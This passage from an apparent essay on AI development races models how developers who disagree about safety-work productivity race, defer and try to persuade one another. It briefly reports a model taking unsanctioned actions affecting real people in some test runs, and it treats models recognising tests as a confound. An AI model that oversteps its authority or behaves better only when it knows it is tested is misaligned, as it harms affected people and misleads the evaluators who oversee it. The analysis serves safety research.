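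Suppose one developer thinks a tenth of the measured drop came from test awareness, while another thinks nine tenths did. The first expects a real-world rate of bad behaviour of about 1.7%, and the second expects about 11.7%. Jensen and colleagues' model measures safety as the odds of good behaviour relative to bad. The first developer thinks the training multiplied those odds by about nine, while the second thinks it multiplied them by only 1.1. Both accept every number in the study, so repeating the same test would not resolve their disagreement.

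Something like this has happened between a developer and a government institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If training explains it, safety work was productive, but if test awareness does, the improvement is much weaker evidence about A.

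In economic theory, such a dispute can last forever. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, study two people with different priors who see the same endless series of signals. If both know how the signals relate to the truth, they normally come to agree. If they are also unsure how to interpret the signals, they may never agree, and new evidence can even drive them further apart. AI developers could avoid this by learning how to interpret the tests, for example by checking the same models' behaviour in real use, as the OpenAI study did. But models also get better at recognising tests, so developers would have to keep repeating that work.

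### Why optimists are the likeliest to race

Developers in the race may not be a fair sample of informed opinion, because people tend to choose options that they overrate. Van den Steen argued in a 2004 paper, *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, that when people pick the option that looks best to them, they are more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them, even if their errors are random.

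For example, suppose every option really has a 50% chance of success, but a person's estimates are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100%. Someone who picks the best-looking of two options will, on average, expect a 67% chance of success. With ten options, the average rises to 91%. The real chance is still 50%, so having more options leads to more disappointment.

Safety research fits this pattern. If each developer chooses among many approaches, it will probably overrate the one it picks and think less of the one its rival picks. Each developer can then believe that it is the safer one, as in Tan's model.

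Selection also affects who races. In an even race with α = β = 1, θ = 0, d = 0 and a price of 0.05, a developer stays in only if it believes that A is at least 0.4. If the true A is 0.4, every developer that underestimates it stays out, and the rest are either right or too optimistic. If the true A is 10, a developer would have to underestimate it by a factor of more than 25 to stay out, so selection hardly matters. Optimists are therefore most over-represented when safety work is barely productive enough to justify racing.

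A related problem, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, arises when any one developer can make a decision for everybody. Several people who all want a good outcome each judge whether an action would be beneficial, and the action happens if even one of them takes it. The decision then rests with whoever has the most favourable estimate.

Suppose that releasing a system would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer releases the system if its estimate is positive. A single developer makes this mistake 16% of the time. If developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes it is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. If five developers released the system only when a majority thought it beneficial, the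 chance of release would be 3%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer more to the group, for instance by discussing the decision or asking why nobody else has acted. A developer that shares a prior with its rivals can treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high. Under open disagreement, the most optimistic developer already knows that the others are more doubtful and thinks they are wrong, so their restraint doesn't change its mind. To defer, it would have to follow a shared rule that it expected to give the wrong answer in this case.

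### Persuading a teammate

Disagreement might also end because someone works to end it. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi, 2024) models two colleagues who work on a project over two periods. The optimist thinks effort can produce breakthroughs, and the sceptic thinks it is wasted. If the optimist achieves a breakthrough in the first period, the sceptic changes their mind and works hard in the second. Because the optimist benefits from the sceptic's success, the optimist works harder at the start than they would with another optimist.

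If x is the effort that an optimist would choose for the project's immediate benefit, its first-period effort when paired with a sceptic is

x · (1 + b·x)

where b is the value of a colleague's breakthrough relative to one's own. With x = 0.4 and b = 1, disagreement raises the optimist's effort from 0.4 to 0.56. But the sceptic makes no effort until something persuades it. With x = 0.4, the mixed pair produces more than two optimists only if b is above about 2.9.

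The 2025 version by Bonomi, on team disagreement, allows degrees of belief. A project's return is either high or low, and a success reveals which. Optimists again work harder at first, because they expect a success to encourage their colleague. Pessimists work less hard, because they expect a success to reveal a low return and discourage their colleague. Suppose the high return is 0.2 and the low return is 0.1, future payoffs are not discounted, and each worker receives the whole return. If one worker puts the chance of a high return at 90% and the other at 10%, the first works about 8% harder than with a like-minded colleague, and the second about 8% less hard. The optimist's effort is larger to begin with, so total effort rises by about 2%.

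Bonomi shows that, for a given average level of optimism, more disagreement always raises the team's expected output. The effect depends on the workers knowing that they disagree. If each worker wrongly assumed that the other agreed, more disagreement would reduce output.

### Persuading a rival

These results depend on each player gaining from the other's success. Bonomi notes that the incentive reverses when another player's output does harm, which makes b negative. With b = −0.5, the optimist in the example reduces its effort from 0.4 to 0.32, because a breakthrough would encourage the other player, whose work harms the optimist. But if lower effort reveals more about the technology than higher effort does, an optimist works harder so that the other player learns less.

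In an AI race, the developer that thinks safety work is more productive usually does better if it doesn't persuade its rival. In the main example from the comparison of the two developers' safety (α = β = 1, θ = 0, d = 0, a price of 0.05 and winner-only risk), a developer that believes A is 40 expects a payoff of 0.227 against a rival that believes A is 10. If it convinced the rival that A was 40, the rival would speed up, and the developer's expected payoff would fall to 0.214. The more doubtful developer, by contrast, would raise its expected payoff from 0.168 to 0.180 by convincing its optimistic rival that A was 10.

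So the doubter, rather than the optimist, now has the motive to persuade. Unlike a teammate's breakthrough, the doubter's most useful results would show that safety methods fail, for example through published tests in which a model that seemed safe behaves badly. Such work might change a rival's behaviour without making the doubter's own system any safer.

An optimist does have reason to persuade a rival that has given up on safety, if that rival could cause a disaster. Suppose that risk is independent, with α = β = 0.5, θ = 0, d = 1 and a price of 0.05, and that developer 1 believes A is 10. If its rival believes A is 0.1, developer 1 expects a payoff of −0.24, because the rival takes hardly any precautions. Convincing the rival that A is 10 would raise this to 0.09. But developer 1 would expect a still higher payoff, 0.16, if the rival believed A was 2.5, because the rival would then be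 both slower and safer. Developer 1 would therefore like to raise its rival's estimate of A, but not all the way to 10.

A rival that understands these motives has good reason to distrust results a competitor chooses to publish. A doubter could publish only the tests its methods failed, and an optimist trying to revive a discouraged rival could publish only the tests its methods passed. The rival would have more reason to change its mind if it could repeat the tests on its own models.
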